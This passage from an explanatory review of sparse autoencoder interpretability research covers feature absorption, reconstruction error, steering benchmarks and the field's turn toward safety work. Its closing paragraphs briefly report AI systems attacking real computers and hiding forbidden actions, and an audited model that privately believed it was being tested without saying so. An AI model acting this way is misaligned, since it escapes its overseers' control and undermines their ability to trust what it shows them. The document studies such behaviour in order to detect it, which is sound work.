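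However, a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favors, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The completely frozen dictionary vectors did clearly worse on two of the tests, scoring 0.58 for variance explained and about 0.6 for editing. They matched the trained SAE at detecting a concept, probably because among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

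Shi and colleagues add that the editing test is informative at only one of the three layers studied, because trained and restricted SAEs both scored near 0.5 at the others. They also cite an experiment by Makelov and others on a circuit in GPT-2 small, in which SAEs with frozen vectors did much worse than trained ones.

The two studies weaken the claim that a high score shows a latent is one of the network's own features. Much of the early case against neurons rested on such scores, because latents seemed much easier to describe than neurons. Neither study shows that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. Korznikov and colleagues present theirs as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and they did not test transcoders.

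### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary trained on real features can still divide them in misleading ways. Suppose a model represents an apostrophe as (1, 0.2) in contractions and (1, −0.2) in possessives. A single latent with the vector (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 in both cases. Two specialized latents leave no error, and only one of them is active at a time. A larger dictionary will therefore tend to split the general latent, even if later layers don't use the difference.

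Researchers call this feature splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme example from Makelov and others, who used data made up of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Across a wide range of sparsity penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, so the loss can favor many latents even when the data contain only two clusters.

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption, a failure in which a general latent stops firing on cases that have their own latents. Let w_1 be a direction for "starts with S" and w_2 a direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is w_1 + w_2 for "short" and w_1 for other words that start with S.

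| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row of the S latent | w_1 | w_1 − w_2 |
| Vector of the "short" latent | w_2 | w_1 + w_2 |
| Reading of the S latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| L1 cost on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the one in which the S latent does not activate on "short". If the penalty also included the greater length of the absorbing vector, it would be 1.41, still less than 2. A researcher who looked at the words that activate the S latent would see only words that start with S, and could easily miss that "short" is absent.

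Chanin and others, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this case in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short". When they ablated a latent for the word "short", the score of the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it rose with dictionary size. The researchers measured these rates only on a spelling task, and the rates depend on thresholds they chose.

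The two directions in the example don't overlap, so the sparsity penalty can cause absorption without any superposition. Absorption is a reason to distrust a latent's label, but it isn't evidence about whether the network shares neurons between features.

### Dictionary size and random starts

Making a dictionary larger can replace its features as well as add new ones. If dictionaries recovered the network's own features, a larger one should only add those that the smaller one had missed. Suppose a model represents ten colors and ten shapes separately. A dictionary with 20 latents can have one for each color and each shape, so every object activates two. A dictionary with 100 latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "red square", so every object activates only one. Training for sparsity favors the combinations once the dictionary has room for them.

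Leask and others looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in these vectors with only 2,304 latents, about four of them active per vector. Many of the original latents therefore seem to have simpler parts, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses those parts.

The same team trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starts. For 94% of the latents in one, the other had a vector whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The agreement is fairly good, though this threshold allows matched vectors to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

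Gerasimov and others found that the latents that change between runs mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have little effect on predictions. But together, these latents span much the same subspace in each run. For example, one run might learn the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but a label for a latent from the first run wouldn't fit any latent from the second. In such cases, researchers can trust a description of the plane more than a description of any single latent.

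### What dictionaries leave out

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of every activation vector, and larger dictionaries only partly solve the problem. Engels and others fitted a formula to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share of the variance falls from about 31% with 16,384 latents to about 22% with a million. Extrapolated to still larger dictionaries, the formula levels off at 18.6%.

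The error is partly systematic. A linear function of the original activation vector predicted most of the variation in the error's squared length from token to token. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the method seems to handle some kinds of content badly.

Small errors matter more when researchers replace several layers at once. If each of 26 layers passed on 95% of a signal and the losses multiplied, only about 26% would remain at the end. Real errors don't combine so simply, but the cross-layer transcoder that replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer model changed the model's top prediction on half of the test prompts.

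Circuit studies usually add the errors back so that the output is correct, but the explanation then depends on a part that nobody has interpreted. When Marks and others removed the residual stream's errors from their SAE circuits, performance dropped severely. In case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

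### Is a concept a direction?

An SAE's decoder scales fixed vectors by strengths and adds them. This makes sense if a larger amount of a vector means more of the same concept and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describes counterexamples to both assumptions in common language models.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to respond with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

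An MLP layer can easily behave like this. If z is the strength along some direction, three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(z − 1) − 2·ReLU(z − 2) + ReLU(z − 3)

which is 1 at z = 2 and 0 whenever z is below 1 or above 3. The layer responds to a medium strength and ignores both weaker and stronger ones. Four groups of neurons like this, each tuned to its own strength, could produce four unrelated effects from one direction.

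However, Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and the model may never produce them on ordinary text. An SAE only has to describe activations that do occur. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that vectors from SAEs or from averaged activations are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. But a vector can steer well without being one the model uses by itself. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

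The result is a stronger objection to the common practice of testing a label by turning up a latent and checking whether the output fits. An effect at one strength may not hold at another. This applies to neurons too, so the write vectors that Shone and Dunlap used for steering could have different effects at different strengths.

Some concepts may also need more than one direction. Engels and others found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two numbers can locate a day on the circle, but an SAE might use seven latents, one per day, with nothing to show that they belong together. Bhalla and others found that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B spread curved structures like this over many more latents than the structures have dimensions.

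### Dictionaries against simpler methods

Supporters of dictionaries can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the dictionaries are useful. A researcher who wants to detect deception needs a latent that fires on deception, whether or not another training run would have produced the same latent. Usefulness is also easier to test, because researchers can compare dictionaries with simpler methods on the same task.

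In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers trained on SAE latents in four conditions where they thought SAEs might help: little training data, unbalanced classes, mislabeled examples, and test data that differ from the training data. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on other inputs, including the raw activations. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions. Adding them to a set of other methods didn't consistently help either.

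Wu and others compared methods of steering Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. To score well on their scale from 0 to 2, an output must express the concept, follow the instruction and remain fluent.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Finetuning a small edit to the activations | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
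| Turning up an SAE latent | 0.165 |

Part of the SAEs' poor result came from the choice of latents, which Wu's group based on automatic labels. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labeled examples to choose latents for the same benchmark. SAE steering then came close to a finetuning method, though it remained below prompting. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better latents than the ones Wu's group chose, but finding them required the kind of labeled data that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

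SAEs did better in an experiment by Marks and others on a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. A person read the latents that most affected the classifier and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The gain in Gemma 2 2B was smaller, from 18.2% to 50.0%. When the researchers ablated equally many random latents instead, accuracy hardly changed. A classifier built from 20 hand-chosen keywords was less accurate than the SAE version in Pythia (67.7%) but more accurate in Gemma (86.7%). After retraining on the edited activations, the SAE version reached 89.0% in Pythia and 92.9% in Gemma.

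In a related comparison, Marks's group used balanced data to choose which units to ablate, and latents beat neurons by 62.9% to 41.5% in Pythia and 56.7% to 5.6% in Gemma. But the group set latents to zero and neurons to their averages, and did not use the best available method for choosing neurons. Arora and colleagues have shown how much the choice of method matters.

These comparisons mostly start from a concept that someone has already named. Shi and colleagues point out that dictionaries can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which the benchmarks don't measure. This ability is probably the best remaining argument for SAEs as a practical tool, although researchers can search the model's own neurons in the same way without training anything.

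### Better training methods

Newer methods reduce some of the failures. In a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. But the Matryoshka SAE was also one of the three that recovered less than 10% of the features in the more realistic artificial data.

Another approach is to train an SAE on how its reconstruction changes the model's output, not only on squared error. Braun and others studied a layer of GPT-2 where the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained on the model's output used two. But SAEs trained only on the output learned different latents from different random starts. A version also trained to reconstruct the activations in later layers was more stable.

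Transcoders have the strongest evidence in their favor because of the Sparse Transformer test. But their training still selects among solutions by sparsity, and a transcoder can replace a layer's mechanism with another that gives the same output, as in the earlier XOR example. Shi and colleagues searched for checks of this kind and found no published version of the frozen-vector test for transcoders.

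### From full decomposition to safety work

Two of the leading groups behind these dictionaries have turned to more immediate problems. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress by results.

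Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its priorities a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models work at other levels of abstraction.

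Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate real cases of misbehavior, such as AI systems attacking real computers and trying to hide forbidden actions. Newer models can also complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. These reasons suggest that a complete decomposition is no longer the team's main route to safer models, but they concern urgency and don't imply that dictionaries find the wrong features.

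*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools, which explains activations without a dictionary. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards only the reconstruction, as in an SAE, so a plausible description can still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.
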